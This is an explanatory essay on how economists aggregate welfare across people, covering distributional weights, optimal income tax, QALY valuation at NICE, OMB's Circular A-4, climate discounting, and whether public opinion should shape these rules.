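Such a weight can be justified in two ways. The first is that an extra dollar adds less utility the more money a person has. If the poorer household gets 2.64 times as much utility from a dollar, weighting converts dollars into utility, and the analyst is doing utilitarian addition. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) defends weights on this ground. The second is aversion to unequal utility. An analyst may think that a unit of utility should count for more when it goes to someone who has little of it, and a positive α in the isoelastic formula gives it that extra weight.

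A dollar's final weight is the extra utility it brings multiplied by the weight the analyst gives that utility. Suppose everyone's utility is 2√y, which makes ε equal to 0.5. A dollar then brings 1.41 times as much utility to a household at half the median as to one at the median. If the analyst also sets α = 1 for utility, each unit of the poorer household's utility counts 1.41 times as much, so the final weight is 2. A second analyst could get the same weight by assuming logarithmic utility (ε = 1) and no aversion to unequal utility. The two analysts would agree about every tax and subsidy, but if a painkiller gave rich and poor the same extra utility, the first would prefer to give it to the poor and the second would be indifferent.

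Evidence about how people value their own money bears on ε, but it can't determine α. Even for ε, the analyst has to assume that Ann and Bob would get the same utility from the same income, because the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary. The Vanderbilt economist Kip Viscusi (2024), in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not...*, treats this assumption as an oversimplification.

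### Income taxation

The modern theory of income taxes began with *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimal Income Taxation*, which James Mirrlees published in 1971. In his model, everyone has the same preferences between consumption and leisure, but some people can earn more per hour than others. The government can see what people earn but not what they could earn. If it taxes high incomes heavily, people who can earn more may work less, which leaves less to redistribute. The government looks for the tax schedule that gives the highest social welfare while raising a fixed amount of revenue.

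Mirrlees didn't simply add up utilities. He first put each one through a concave transformation, a curve that flattens out as utility rises, so that gains to people with low utility count for more. In his numerical examples a person with consumption c and leisure l has utility u = log c + log l, and the planner maximizes the sum of

−e^(−βu)/β.

As β approaches 0, this becomes the plain sum. Mirrlees also tried β = 1, which makes the expression −1/(cl). Suppose two people have equal leisure, but one consumes half as much as the other. A dollar brings the poorer person twice as much utility because of the logarithm, and each unit of that utility counts twice as much because of the transformation. The planner therefore values a dollar to the poorer person four times as highly, and only one of the two doublings comes from the diminishing utility of money.

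Mirrlees chose β himself. Manski observes that nobody in this literature has based the degree of concavity on a study of what the population thinks about equity. Researchers want the planner to care about inequality, so they pick a curve that ensures it. The curve's meaning is also hard to pin down, because everyone in the model has the same preferences. A planner who took −1/(cl) to be each person's utility and added it up untransformed would choose the same taxes. To call the second doubling fairness rather than a different measurement of utility, we need a separate measure of utility, such as one built from gambles. Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet concluded in 2018 that any choice of utility measure is so value-laden that one might as well treat the utilities as ethical constructs.

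Mirrlees called his article an exploration, and he warned that the best tax schedule was sensitive to the distribution of skills and to the assumed preferences for income and leisure, neither of which is easy to estimate. We can't tell from theory alone whether a worker will work more or less when taxes go up. The assumed preferences matter because they determine both the utilities being summed and the revenue a tax will raise. Manski thinks economists still know too little about these preferences to evaluate actual tax policies credibly.

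Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva (2016), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, skip the utilities and assign a weight directly to an extra dollar in each person's hands. A small tax reform is an improvement if the weighted gains exceed the weighted losses. For a flat tax whose proceeds go back to everyone in equal payments, the best rate is

t = (1 − g)/(1 − g + e).

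Here e measures how strongly people's earnings respond to the share they keep after tax, and g is the income-weighted average of people's welfare weights, scaled so that their ordinary average is 1. g falls below 1 when the weights favour people with low incomes. If e = 0.5, a g of 0.8 gives a tax rate of 29% and a g of 0.5 gives 50%. If an extra dollar counts the same whoever receives it, g is 1 and there should be no redistributive tax.

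The weights can depend on almost anything. They might be lower for someone whose income came from luck, or for someone who would work if benefits were less generous. Saez and Stantcheva wanted to allow for such considerations because actual tax systems seem to reflect them, and a sum of utilities can't easily do so. They write that the weights "directly capture society's concerns for fairness". Manski replies that this phrase may be as hard to interpret as "general welfare" in the Constitution. The method does make the value judgement explicit, as a number attached to a dollar. But it also merges the two reasons for weighting, so an economist who learned that money matters less to the rich than he or she had assumed would no longer have to change anything. Other researchers infer such weights from existing taxes or ask the public for them.

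### Health

Health economists mostly add up quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1, being dead counts as 0, and a year in poorer health counts as something in between, or less than 0 if people consider it worse than being dead. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses QALYs to decide whether the National Health Service should pay for new treatments.

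The numbers come from the public. In a time trade-off interview, someone who is indifferent between ten years in a state of health and seven years in full health gives that state a value of 0.7. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,200 such interviews, held in 2023 with a representative sample of UK adults. The EQ-5D-5L is a questionnaire that describes health by five levels of difficulty in each of five areas, from mobility to anxiety and depression, which gives 3,125 possible states. The study covered 102 of these states. Each person valued ten, and a statistical model supplied values for the rest of the 3,125. The worst possible state has a value of −0.567.

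This is serious work on people's preferences, and Manski admires the effort to measure them. But the interviews cover health states, not how one patient's gain should compare with another's. Analysts supply that comparison by counting a year of full health as 1 for everyone, much like setting everyone's best option to 1 and worst to 0. They also decide to average the respondents' answers and to add up patients' QALYs, mostly without regard to who gets them. A notable exception is that NICE multiplies QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 for the most severe conditions, to give priority to people in worse health. NICE set those multipliers to cost about as much overall as the premium for end-of-life treatments that they replaced in 2022.

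In *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, Manski and Mullahy (2026), who both advised on the UK study, question the averaging. They suggest that a planner could instead rank policies by a quantile of the population's utilities, such as the median or the level that 10% of people fall below. A lower quantile means more aversion to inequality, and the limiting case is maximin. Suppose five people have the same illness and value a year with it at 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and −1. A drug that costs £16,000 a year would restore each of them to full health.

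| What the planner looks at | Value without the drug | Gain from the drug | Cost per unit gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.32 | 0.68 | £23,500 |
| Median | 0.60 | 0.40 | £40,000 |
| Lowest value | −1.00 | 2.00 | £8,000 |

NICE's usual limit is between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY under changes announced in December 2025. If we apply that range to every row, the drug passes on the mean, fails on the median, and passes easily for a planner who cares only about the person who suffers most.

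Quantiles are attractive because they require less measurement. To find the median person we only need to put people in order, so changing the fifth person's answer from −1 to −3 would not affect the median, though it would lower the mean to −0.08. Manski and Mullahy get the necessary ordering by treating a given number of years in full health as equally good for everyone, then placing each person's prospects on that scale. This is still an interpersonal comparison, but a weaker one than the sum needs.

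The same feature is also the main drawback, because a planner who looks at the median doesn't care how badly off the fifth person is and would see no value in a treatment that helped only that person. The planner can reduce this problem by comparing a second quantile when two policies tie on the first, an idea Manski proposed for individual choices in 1988. Manski and Mullahy acknowledge that somebody must still pick the quantiles and their order, and they don't favour the median over any other quantile. They argue more strongly that treating the mean as the only reasonable choice is indefensible, and the example seems to support them.

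The averaging also involves less visible decisions. The interview format doesn't let people express values far below 0. The UK team used a Tobit model, which treats the lowest answers as cut off and estimates how much lower they would have been, assuming the true values follow a bell curve. Manski and Mullahy object that the results are fragile if that assumption is wrong, and that people may not have definite preferences about extremely bad health. They also mention a worry that society may not want a few very negative answers to influence its health policy so much. How much influence those answers should have is a question about how to combine preferences, and the choice of statistical model partly settles it.

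NICE requires values that come from choices made by a representative UK sample. On 27 August 2026 it confirmed that it would adopt a new set of values in place of one based on a simpler questionnaire and interviews from the 1990s. It had rejected another set, which researchers published for England in 2018, because of concerns about the data and the modelling. The new values will apply only to evaluations that start after NICE updates its manuals.

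The people interviewed in 2023 were less willing than their predecessors to give up years of life to avoid poor health. NICE's *The EQ-5D-5L*, a set of questions and answers for its consultation, reports that in 37 past appraisals this made cancer drugs more cost-effective, and made drugs for other conditions that improved quality of life without prolonging life less cost-effective. Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, warns on behalf of the pharmaceutical industry's trade association that patients could lose access to some medicines. The industry has an obvious interest in saying this, but NICE also accepted that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could lose out. It went ahead because it considered the new values more accurate.

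They may well be, but NICE acknowledges that the shift reflects changes in the questionnaire and the modelling as well as in what people want. Money may therefore move from people with chronic illnesses to people with cancer, even though nobody has argued that cancer patients have a better claim.

### Regulation and public spending

In standard cost–benefit analysis, analysts estimate how much each person would pay for a policy, or to prevent it, and add up the amounts. People with more money can pay more. Manski discusses a 2015 review of criminal justice policy by Patricio Domínguez-Rivera and Steven Raphael, who note that analysts using this method would recommend moving police officers from a poor neighbourhood to a wealthy one. They find this troubling, but they defend the method by appealing to Kaldor's compensation test and recommend assessing equity separately. Manski objects that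 they give no guidance on how to combine the two assessments.

Weighting all dollars equally gives people's utility unequal weights. If ε is 1.4, a unit of utility to someone on half the median income counts only 0.38 times as much as a unit to someone at the median.

On 9 November 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies assess their rules, issued a new version of its guidance, Circular A-4. It gave agencies the formula for w above, with ε = 1.4. Viscusi works out what this means if the median income is $75,000:

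| Household income | Weight with ε = 1.4 |
|---|---|
| $25,000 | 4.66 |
| $50,000 | 1.76 |
| $75,000 | 1.00 |
| $200,000 | 0.25 |
| $400,000 | 0.10 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.03 |

OMB justified the weights on the grounds that an extra dollar is worth less to someone with a higher income. In Viscusi's reconstruction, OMB's formula adds up identical utility functions and counts each person's utility equally, so the weights include no extra aversion to unequal utility. OMB cited six lines of evidence for its figure of 1.4. It set aside a review of earlier estimates that arrived at 1.6, because the review counted 75 estimates twice. Viscusi could find no account of how OMB combined the evidence and concludes that 1.4 was a judgement call by officials that no other researcher could replicate. All past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis signed a letter against including the weights, though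 they supported reporting who gains and who loses.

Viscusi also argues that the weights don't reflect society's values. President Biden had promised not to raise taxes on households with incomes below $400,000, but the circular would have valued a dollar to such a household at ten cents. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to ε = 0, the value that unweighted analysis assumes, since almost no government taxes people as if a dollar mattered equally to everyone.

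OMB told agencies not to apply the income weights to deaths. Agencies value a reduction in the risk of dying at about $12 million per expected death, whoever is at risk. With the weights, preventing a death would have been worth about $56 million among households on $25,000 and about $1.2 million among those on $400,000. OMB reasoned that richer people would pay more for safety, and that a uniform figure already corrects for this. The correction is exactly right only if willingness to pay for safety rises by 1.4% for every 1% rise in income, the same rate at which the weights fall. Most of the labour-market estimates that Viscusi cites lie between about 0.5% and 0.7%. At 0.6%, a person on half the median income would pay at a rate of $7.9 million per death avoided, and weighting this by 2.64 gives $20.9 million, compared with the uniform $12 million.

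Applied consistently, OMB's formula would value poorer people's lives more highly than those of people at the median. OMB nevertheless exempted reductions in mortality risk from the formula and kept a uniform value for them. Because these reductions make up most of the benefits of federal regulation, the formula did not apply to most of those benefits. Viscusi also supports the uniform value, and openly calls it a normative judgement.

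Agencies had little time to use the weights. According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, the new Circular A-4 applied to proposed rules from March 2024, and OMB rescinded it in February 2025. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14192* (2025) ordered the rescission and reinstated the 2003 version. In April, OMB's director also rescinded the companion guidance on government spending and reinstated its 1992 version (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). The executive order aims to reduce the cost of regulation and contains no argument about the value of a dollar to the poor.

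The 2022 edition of the British Treasury's guidance, the Green Book, suggests optional distributional weights with an elasticity of 1.3, so a pound at half the median income counts 2.46 times as much as a pound at the median. The same edition uses an elasticity of 1 to calculate the discount rate, which determines how much future benefits count. In both places the elasticity describes how quickly the value of money falls as people get richer. Using 1.3 throughout would raise the standard discount rate from 3.5% to 4.1%. People's preferences can hardly be the source of both figures, though there may be practical reasons for keeping the older figure of 1.

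### Climate change

Climate economists have to compare the cost of cutting emissions now with damage that mostly falls on people who aren't born yet. They usually calculate the discount rate as

r = δ + ηg,

where g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The number η has the same role as ε. If future people will be richer, an extra dollar will do less for them. The number δ reduces the value of future utility simply because it comes later. A positive δ therefore gives people a lower weight for being born later, however poor they may be.

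In his 2007 review for the British government, Nicholas Stern set δ at 0.1% and η at 1. William Nordhaus of Yale used 1.5% and 2. If consumption grows by 2% a year, the different combinations give these present values for $1 million of damage a century from now:

| δ | η | Discount rate | Present value of the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 2.1% | $125,000 |
| 1.5% | 1 | 3.5% | $32,000 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 4.1% | $18,000 |
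| 1.5% | 2 | 5.5% | $4,700 |

Stern also expected slower growth, about 1.3%, which lowers his discount rate to 1.4% and raises the present value to $249,000. Stern concluded that governments should cut emissions fast and deeply, while Nordhaus concluded that they should start slowly.

Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about where the rule should come from. Stern argued on moral grounds that a person's date of birth shouldn't matter, and kept δ above zero only to allow for the chance that humanity won't survive. Nordhaus chose values that fit the returns people get on their savings and investments. This bases the rule only partly on the preferences of the people it affects, because market returns reflect how living people trade off their own consumption over time, and wealthier people influence them more. The people who will suffer the damage have no influence on them. Manski notes that nobody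 can ask future generations which rate they would prefer. Economists could in principle ask the people alive today, but in practice they choose the rate themselves.

In models that divide the world into regions, a planner who adds up utilities and assumes that an extra dollar benefits people less as they get richer will want to move a great deal of money from rich countries to poor ones, whatever happens to the climate. Many modellers prevent this with Negishi weights, named after Takashi Negishi, who showed in 1960 that a competitive market outcome maximizes a weighted sum of utilities in which each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility of income. With logarithmic utility, someone who consumes $40,000 a year gets ten times the weight of someone who consumes $4,000. An extra dollar gives the poorer person ten times as much utility, so the weights cancel the difference and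 a dollar counts the same everywhere.

The modellers justify this by saying that governments won't make such transfers and that a climate model should be about climate. But the result is odd, because the model gives less weight to a dollar for richer descendants without giving more weight to a dollar for poorer people alive today. With η = 2, and before any allowance for δ, a dollar to a future person four times as rich as we are counts as a sixteenth of a dollar to us. Yet if one living person is four times as rich as another, a dollar to either counts the same.

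### How well do the usual defences hold up?

Samuelson argued that economists may work out the consequences of any value judgement. This defence fits Mirrlees well, because he explored what would follow from a formula and said that he was assuming it. It is less convincing when the result goes straight into a decision. When NICE turns down a drug, the patient does not get it, and the refusal comes with no caveat that it depends on whether QALYs ought to be added up. In the American circulars, OMB put the weighting formula in footnotes, and Viscusi doubts that many readers could have calculated numbers from it.

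Testing several values of a parameter can help a lot. For the two kinds of household at the start of this section, "the regulation passes if ε is above 1" is more useful than either verdict alone, because an official who has a view about ε can apply it. For climate damage, the test mostly shows how large the disagreement is, since the highest value in the table is more than 26 times the lowest. Analysts also tend to vary the numbers inside a formula but keep the formula itself. Adjusting the price per QALY, for example, would not reveal that the drug for five patients passes on the mean because one of them suffers so much.

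Tractability is sometimes a good reason to choose a rule. NICE's analysts can calculate the average number of QALYs by combining the average value of each health state from a survey with the time that patients in a trial spend in each state. Manski and Mullahy point out that nothing equivalent works for medians, so a planner who wanted the median number of QALYs would have to know how people's values and their health vary together. But tractability can't justify the choice between 1.4 and 1, or between Stern's δ and Nordhaus's, because the arithmetic is equally easy either way.

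The remaining defence is that analysts should measure efficiency and leave fairness to people whom voters can remove. Blomquist, an official reviewer of the draft circular, took this view in *Advice on guidance peer review of draft Circular A-4 regulatory analysis*. In Blomquist's view, the main estimate should use ordinary market values, analysts should report distributional effects alongside it, and decision makers should weigh the two. Viscusi adds that regulation is often a wasteful way to help the poor. OMB's weights could justify spending up to $116,400 to protect a $25,000 house whose owner earns $25,000 a year. The owner would prefer $70,700 in cash to the protection, and giving the cash instead would save everyone else $45,700.

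This argument is strong if somebody will actually pay the cash. If nobody will, the choice is between protecting the house and doing nothing for the owner, so it doesn't matter that cash would be cheaper. Decision makers also need to know how to use the separate information on fairness. As an example, Manski cites a 2023 report in which a committee of the US National Academies called for a "fair, equitable, and just" move away from fossil fuels. The committee didn't define any of these words or explain what should happen if equity and employment conflicted.

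Elected governments sometimes step in, though seldom on the aggregation rule itself. The UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) gave ministers a limited power to set the standard cost per QALY that NICE will accept. NICE's *Changes to cost effectiveness threshold next steps* (2025) explains that ministers are responsible for the medicines budget, but that the power doesn't extend to NICE's methods or individual decisions. NICE therefore still decides whether to average people's values and when one patient's QALY should count for more than another's.

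## Why are people seldom asked, and should their answer count?

An economist designing a tax could ask taxpayers how to combine their interests. Manski claims that public economists, who study taxes and government spending, don't try to learn taxpayers' views on this. That is nearly true of research on optimal taxation, although Matthew Weinzierl has asked Americans to rank tax policies based on different principles. It is also true of most cost–benefit analysis. Analysts often ask people what they would pay for cleaner air or safer roads, but seldom ask how much a poor person's dollar should count.

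Health economics is an exception, because researchers there have often asked the public how to share health between people. *Empirical research on ethical preferences* (Schokkaert and Tarroux, 2021) reports a near consensus among respondents that a plain sum of QALYs is unacceptable. Most cost-effectiveness studies still use that sum, so analysts mostly leave the public's answers aside. A small field called empirical social choice also puts the problems of social choice theory to ordinary people. In an early study, Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel (1984) found that Israeli students distinguished between needs and tastes when judging how to share things out.

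Even these researchers usually ask about income or health rather than utility. Someone who wants to move money from rich to poor may think that the money does the poor more good, or that the utility of the poor should count for more, and their answer doesn't show which. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, found only one earlier study of how the public would combine well-being itself across people. They put the question to 2,068 adults in the UK.

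### Why economists haven't asked

People are seldom asked partly because of a division of labour left by Robbins and Samuelson, in which economists work out consequences and society supplies the values. Finding out what society values then looks like someone else's job, usually a legislature's. But legislatures rarely supply a formula, and British ministers have left NICE to choose its own. Layard and Oparina agree that the right degree of equality is an ethical question with no scientific answer. What the public thinks about it, however, is a factual question that economists can investigate without taking sides.

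Moral philosophers do consider such values part of their field, but they too have seldom asked people about them. Manski complains that they argue for the properties a rule should have regardless of whether the members of society agree.

Economists also tend to assume that people care only about their own consumption and leisure. If that were true, there would be little point in asking people about the rule, since everyone would name whichever one benefited them most. Manski proves that people's behaviour may not reveal it if the assumption is false. Suppose a surgeon would give up $5,000 a year to live in a more equal country. Under any given tax system, the surgeon's choice of working hours changes the surgeon's own income but has almost no effect on the distribution of income among millions of people. The surgeon therefore works exactly as many hours as a selfish surgeon with otherwise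 the same tastes. But if the surgeon could set the tax rates, he or she might set them higher than a selfish surgeon would.

The proof requires that people always welcome a better outcome for themselves, whatever the distribution, and that each person's choice is too small to affect the distribution. Manski admits that some behaviour doesn't fit, such as small donations to large charities. But for decisions about work and spending, an economist who studies only behaviour will conclude that people are selfish whether or not they are.

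Surveys could reveal views that behaviour doesn't, but economists have traditionally distrusted answers that have no consequences for the respondent. Schokkaert and Tarroux think this distrust is misplaced here, and they seem right. Such answers are a poor guide to what someone will do, because behaviour also reflects self-interest and the wish to make a good impression. But a researcher who wants to know what people think is fair has good reason to keep respondents' own money out of the question.

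### What makes the questions hard

Survey questions usually leave out relevant facts, and respondents fill them in for themselves. In surveys from the 1990s, East Germans appeared to want more redistribution than West Germans. The economist Andreas Kuhn compared what respondents thought people earned with what they thought people should earn. The two groups wanted the same amount of inequality, but East Germans believed there was more of it to begin with. A researcher who asked only about redistribution would have mistaken this difference in beliefs for a difference in values, perhaps a legacy of communism.

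Manski has worried about incomplete scenarios since 1999. He proposes letting people answer in probabilities, such as a 70% chance that they would choose the first policy, to express their uncertainty about whatever the question omits. This wouldn't help when the wording itself changes what people value. In a Finnish survey by Pirttilä and Uusitalo, the same respondents seemed only mildly averse to income inequality when asked about a tax on high earners, but strongly averse when asked about two possible wage distributions. Perhaps they thought that taxpayers had earned their money, distrusted the government to spend it well, or simply favoured whatever the question presented as the starting point. An analyst who wants a single number has to decide which answers to use.

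Self-interest is a further problem, because people with low incomes support redistribution more than people with high incomes do. In an experiment in Buenos Aires, respondents who learned that they were poorer than they had thought went on to ask for more redistribution. Researchers can avoid this by having people decide for strangers. Schokkaert and Tarroux explain the logic by writing a person's overall ranking as

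v = u(own payment) + k × w(everyone's payments),

where w is the person's view of what is good for the group and k is how much they care about it. If their own payment is the same whatever they choose, u can't affect the choice, and the choice reveals w. The alternative is to put people behind a veil of ignorance, but then their attitudes to risk affect the answer, and respondents often choose differently there than they do as outside observers.

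Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021), in *Interpreting the Will of the People*, let participants decide for groups of five strangers and tried to exclude paternalism, the tendency to discount other people's preferences because one disagrees with them. Such designs isolate w well, but someone who divides a few tasks or dollars among strangers in a laboratory may not apply the same principles to a country.

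It is also hard to know what people have agreed to when they endorse a rule. Someone may accept that total benefit should be as large as possible, then change their mind on learning that this selects Policy A in the three-person example, which leaves the third person with 1 instead of 4. Few people have heard of the main theories of distributive justice, and a researcher who explains them first may influence the answers. Gaertner and Schokkaert, in *Empirical Social Choice*, argue that nobody can apply a theory of justice in the real world without this kind of evidence. The book's chapter on method, *Empirical social choice*, suggests asking about one axiom at a time, since a single axiom is much easier to understand than a whole theory. But Ambuehl and Bernheim point out that people might endorse axioms that contradict one another. Each of Arrow's five conditions sounds reasonable, so a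 respondent could accept all five even though no rule satisfies them all.

Ambuehl and Bernheim avoid this by having participants choose outcomes and then inferring the rule. With five people and three options, there are 42 essentially different combinations of rankings. Even counting only rules that always pick a single winner, there are 3⁴², or about 10²⁰, because a rule can pick any of the three options for each combination. No experiment can test them all, so researchers have to list plausible rules and find the one that fits each participant best. Ambuehl and Bernheim also searched their data for common patterns that their list had missed.

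Even simpler questions can confuse people. Layard and Oparina asked how valuable it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point from various starting levels, and 21% of respondents said the questions made no sense to them at all. Schokkaert and Tarroux recommend a second round, in which respondents learn what their first answers imply and hear some arguments. In one small health study, people who went through such a process became less averse to health inequality between rich and poor. They may have understood the issue better, or the researchers' choice of arguments may have swayed them.

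No survey method can reach people who don't exist yet. Having the living decide for them doesn't remove self-interest, because everyone alive belongs to the group that would bear the burden. The living also disagree about who should be included. Manski notes that some people may want to count future generations or other forms of life, and others may not. A survey of the population can't settle that question without first assuming part of the answer.

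### Does democracy require deferring to the public?

Ambuehl and Bernheim mention the view that policy makers in a representative democracy ought to defer to citizens' judgements about how to combine preferences. Layard and Oparina partly follow this approach by reporting the median answer, consistent with the idea that the median voter should decide. The view is appealing because a planner spends the group's money and uses its authority, and the rule largely determines who benefits. If citizens may vote on tax rates, it is odd that they have no say over the values experts use to calculate those rates.

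One objection is that a survey is not a vote, because respondents spend a few minutes on an unfamiliar question, hear no opposing case and aren't responsible for the result. A researcher can survey thousands of people without giving any of them a say. In *Making political philosophy public*, Baderin warns that using social science and engaging with the public don't always go together.

Baderin (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, raises a deeper objection, that legitimate political decisions often depend on leaving underlying disagreements unexplored. Members of a parliament may agree on a health budget for different reasons, and asking them to agree on the principle behind it could end the agreement. Someone who favours deferring to citizens can reply that somebody will choose the principle anyway, and that an official's choice isn't made more legitimate by going unnoticed. This reply is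 good where the analysis determines the decision, as it often does at NICE, but weaker where elected politicians weigh the analysis among many other considerations. In either case, citizens who disagree about the rule can't all get their way, so deferring to them requires a second-order rule for settling their disagreement.

Schokkaert and Tarroux make the more modest argument that in a democracy, it is nearly impossible to put a theory of justice into practice without enough public support. They don't claim that majority support makes a view of justice right. But even someone who thinks the majority is mistaken has to persuade people, and so needs to know what they currently believe. This is a convincing reason to ask people, but it doesn't show that their answers should count in deciding which rule is correct.

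### Should preferences about other people count?

Another argument for counting people's views is that economists are already committed to respecting preferences. In a review that Manski quotes, Ernst Fehr and Gary Charness argue that economists therefore shouldn't calculate the best policy as if people cared only about their own consumption, when experiments show that many also care about inequality. Economists who accept people's tastes in what they consume need a reason to disregard their dislike of poverty.

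One of Manski's models shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is only enough of a treatment for a fraction φ of the population, and a lottery decides who gets access. Access is worth 1 unit to each person who gets it. Everyone also dislikes unequal access, and the dislike is greatest when half the population has access and half doesn't. If its strength is 3φ(1 − φ), average utility changes by

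φ − 3φ(1 − φ).

If there is enough treatment for half the population, the result is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so a utilitarian planner who counts this dislike treats nobody. If there is enough for 80%, the result is 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, and the planner uses the whole supply. The decision changes at two-thirds. A planner who ignored the dislike would always use the whole supply.

In this example everyone has the same preferences, and before the lottery they would all rather that nobody had access to a useful treatment than that half of them did. A planner who treats half the population therefore overrules a unanimous preference. Withholding the treatment from everyone seems perverse, but anyone who thinks the planner should treat half of them must believe that some preferences don't deserve to count.

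In a passage that Manski quotes, Marc Fleurbaey writes that economists and political philosophers ignore altruism and jealousy so that what people receive doesn't depend on who happens to be liked or disliked. Suppose Ann and Bob would each gain 1 unit from a benefit that only one of them can have. If Ann has three friends who would each gain 0.2 from her good fortune, giving it to her produces 1.6 units in total, and Bob loses because he has no friends. If two neighbours also dislike him enough to lose 0.2 each when he does well, giving it to him would produce only 0.6. Manski treats the convention as a way to simplify the analysis, but Fleurbaey seems to have a good moral reason for it.

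Fleurbaey's objection doesn't apply to every preference about other people. In the treatment example, people dislike unequal access no matter who misses out, so counting that dislike doesn't favour popular people. The surgeon's wish for a more equal country is also impersonal. A planner could answer Fleurbaey by counting impersonal preferences and ignoring those about particular individuals. Preferences about groups would need separate treatment because, as Manski recognizes, some people favour discrimination. The planner would have to exclude those preferences too, and would need a reason other than that the population wants them excluded.

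Harsanyi accepted a restriction of this kind in a 1977 essay, where he excluded clearly antisocial preferences from the social welfare function, naming sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Suppose a hundred spectators would each gain 0.1 units from the humiliation of someone who would lose 5. Adding the gains and losses would favour the humiliation by 10 to 5, but Harsanyi's planner counts only the loss. He argued that utilitarians care about others out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help that person hurt someone else.

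Critics can reply, as Arrow would, that excluding some preferences lets the theorist judge the population. Manski stresses that utilitarian addition can include any mixture of affection and hostility. Exclusion is also difficult in practice because different motives can produce the same answer on a questionnaire. A patient who loses the lottery may object to unequal access out of fairness or out of envy, and Harsanyi would count only the objection based on fairness.

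Still, Harsanyi's position is easier to defend in the case of the spectators. It is hard to see why their enjoyment should become a reason to humiliate someone merely because there are many of them. But excluding such preferences limits his aggregation theorem, because once a planner removes some preferences on moral grounds, the unanimity premise applies only to those that remain.

### Public opinion as evidence about justice

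People's opinions might also help us find out which rule is right. Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium tests principles against considered judgements, but it leaves open whose judgements to use. Most philosophers use their own. Gaertner and Schokkaert would include other people's common-sense opinions. Schokkaert and Tarroux add that the intuitions of a white, male, highly educated professor with an income in the top tenth may be strongly biased.

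The political philosopher David Miller has the most developed version of this view, which Baderin, Busen and colleagues debate with him in *Who cares what the people think?* (2018). Miller objects to what he calls the Armchair View, on which philosophers can work out what justice means from their own grasp of the concept. When two philosophers who rely on this method disagree, they have no way to settle it. Philosophers are also politically unusual, with 80% calling themselves liberal in American figures from 1999, compared with 18% of the public. And they may adjust their intuitions to suit their theories. For example, few philosophers give desert a central role in distributive justice, though most other people do.

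Miller argues that people's beliefs, after some correction, help to determine what justice is, rather than just providing useful evidence about it. The obvious objection is that many societies have supported slavery. Miller answers that theorists should look for the principles underlying people's opinions about particular practices, and correct those opinions where they conflict with the principles. A society that believes in equal treatment can then be wrong about slavery by its own standards.

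Baderin doubts that opinions have this structure. Surveys in Britain and the United States find strong support for equality of opportunity and strong opposition to inheritance tax. Miller's method suggests that people would support the tax if they saw what their principle implied. But in one British study, some participants objected that the tax took money from people who had worked for it. When interviewers pointed out that the heirs hadn't worked for it, these participants didn't change their minds but looked for another reason, such as the claim that families deserve to keep what they earn. Their opposition to the tax seems to have been more basic than any principle they gave for it.

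Baderin also borrows an argument from the philosopher David Enoch. We keep a watch's battery charged because the watch is supposed to show the correct time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery would do no harm. Similarly, if people's beliefs determine what is just, it is unclear why a theorist should correct them. If they do need correcting, there seems to be a standard of justice apart from what people think.

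Correction is also difficult when people are merely misinformed, because an analyst must partly guess what they would think if they had the facts. Americans tend to overestimate how easily people move up in their society, and Europeans to overestimate the risk of staying poor, and these beliefs influence how much redistribution they want. But when Ilyana Kuziemko and co-workers informed Americans about rising inequality, the participants became more concerned about it, yet their support for redistributive income taxes barely changed, apparently because they distrusted the government. Moral judgements can also distort people's grasp of the facts. In another experiment, participants read about a man who left a restaurant without paying. A week later, those told that he enjoyed getting away with theft remembered a larger bill than those told that he was rushing to his injured daughter.

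Miller can point out that he has revised his theory in response to public opinion. He expected people to reward performance when they divide money within a group whose members have only a working relationship. They did, but they also moved somewhat towards equal shares, so he now allows that equality may serve as a convenient default when it is unclear who deserves what. This is a fair answer to the charge that he finds only what he is looking for, though it doesn't solve Enoch's problem.

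Baderin instead proposes using public opinion only as evidence, and only about particular cases. Philosophers still propose the principles and fit them to the judgements. Members of the public have less theory to protect, so their reactions to a case are less likely to reflect a principle they already hold. Baderin finds the evidence that philosophers are more reliable too weak to justify ignoring everyone else, even if philosophers have more practice at judging cases carefully. Baderin's approach seems the best use of the public's answers, because it lets common opinion count against a theory without making slavery just wherever it is popular.

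### Sen's objection to judging by utilities alone

Most of these proposals assume that social states should be judged only by the utilities they contain. Amartya Sen named this assumption "welfarism" and called it "very restrictive". Suppose a tax lowers a rich person's utility from 10 to 8 and raises a poor person's from 4 to 7. If the poor person instead tortured the rich one, with the same effects on their utilities, a welfarist would have to judge the two changes alike. Sen used an example of this kind in 1979 to argue that rights matter as well as utilities.

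Manski finds the objection puzzling. A person's utility can reflect anything the person cares about, including rights, so if torture horrifies the neighbours, their utilities will fall and the two cases will differ. This reply works when enough people know and care. Sen's point still holds when they don't, because a wrong that troubles nobody but its victim would count only as the victim's loss of utility.

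The public seems to agree with Sen, which creates a further difficulty for those who would defer to it. People usually want to know why someone is badly off before deciding how much help that person should get, and they treat effort differently from luck. Schokkaert concludes in *Mr. Fairmind is Post-Welfarist* that popular opinions about justice conflict sharply with the assumptions of traditional welfare economics. An economist can't promise to follow those opinions and also insist that the rule use only utilities.

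## Which rules do people choose for a group?

Some experiments imitate the veil of ignorance by having a group choose a rule for paying its members before anyone knows who will get how much. Others have people decide for strangers.

### Groups that didn't know their own incomes

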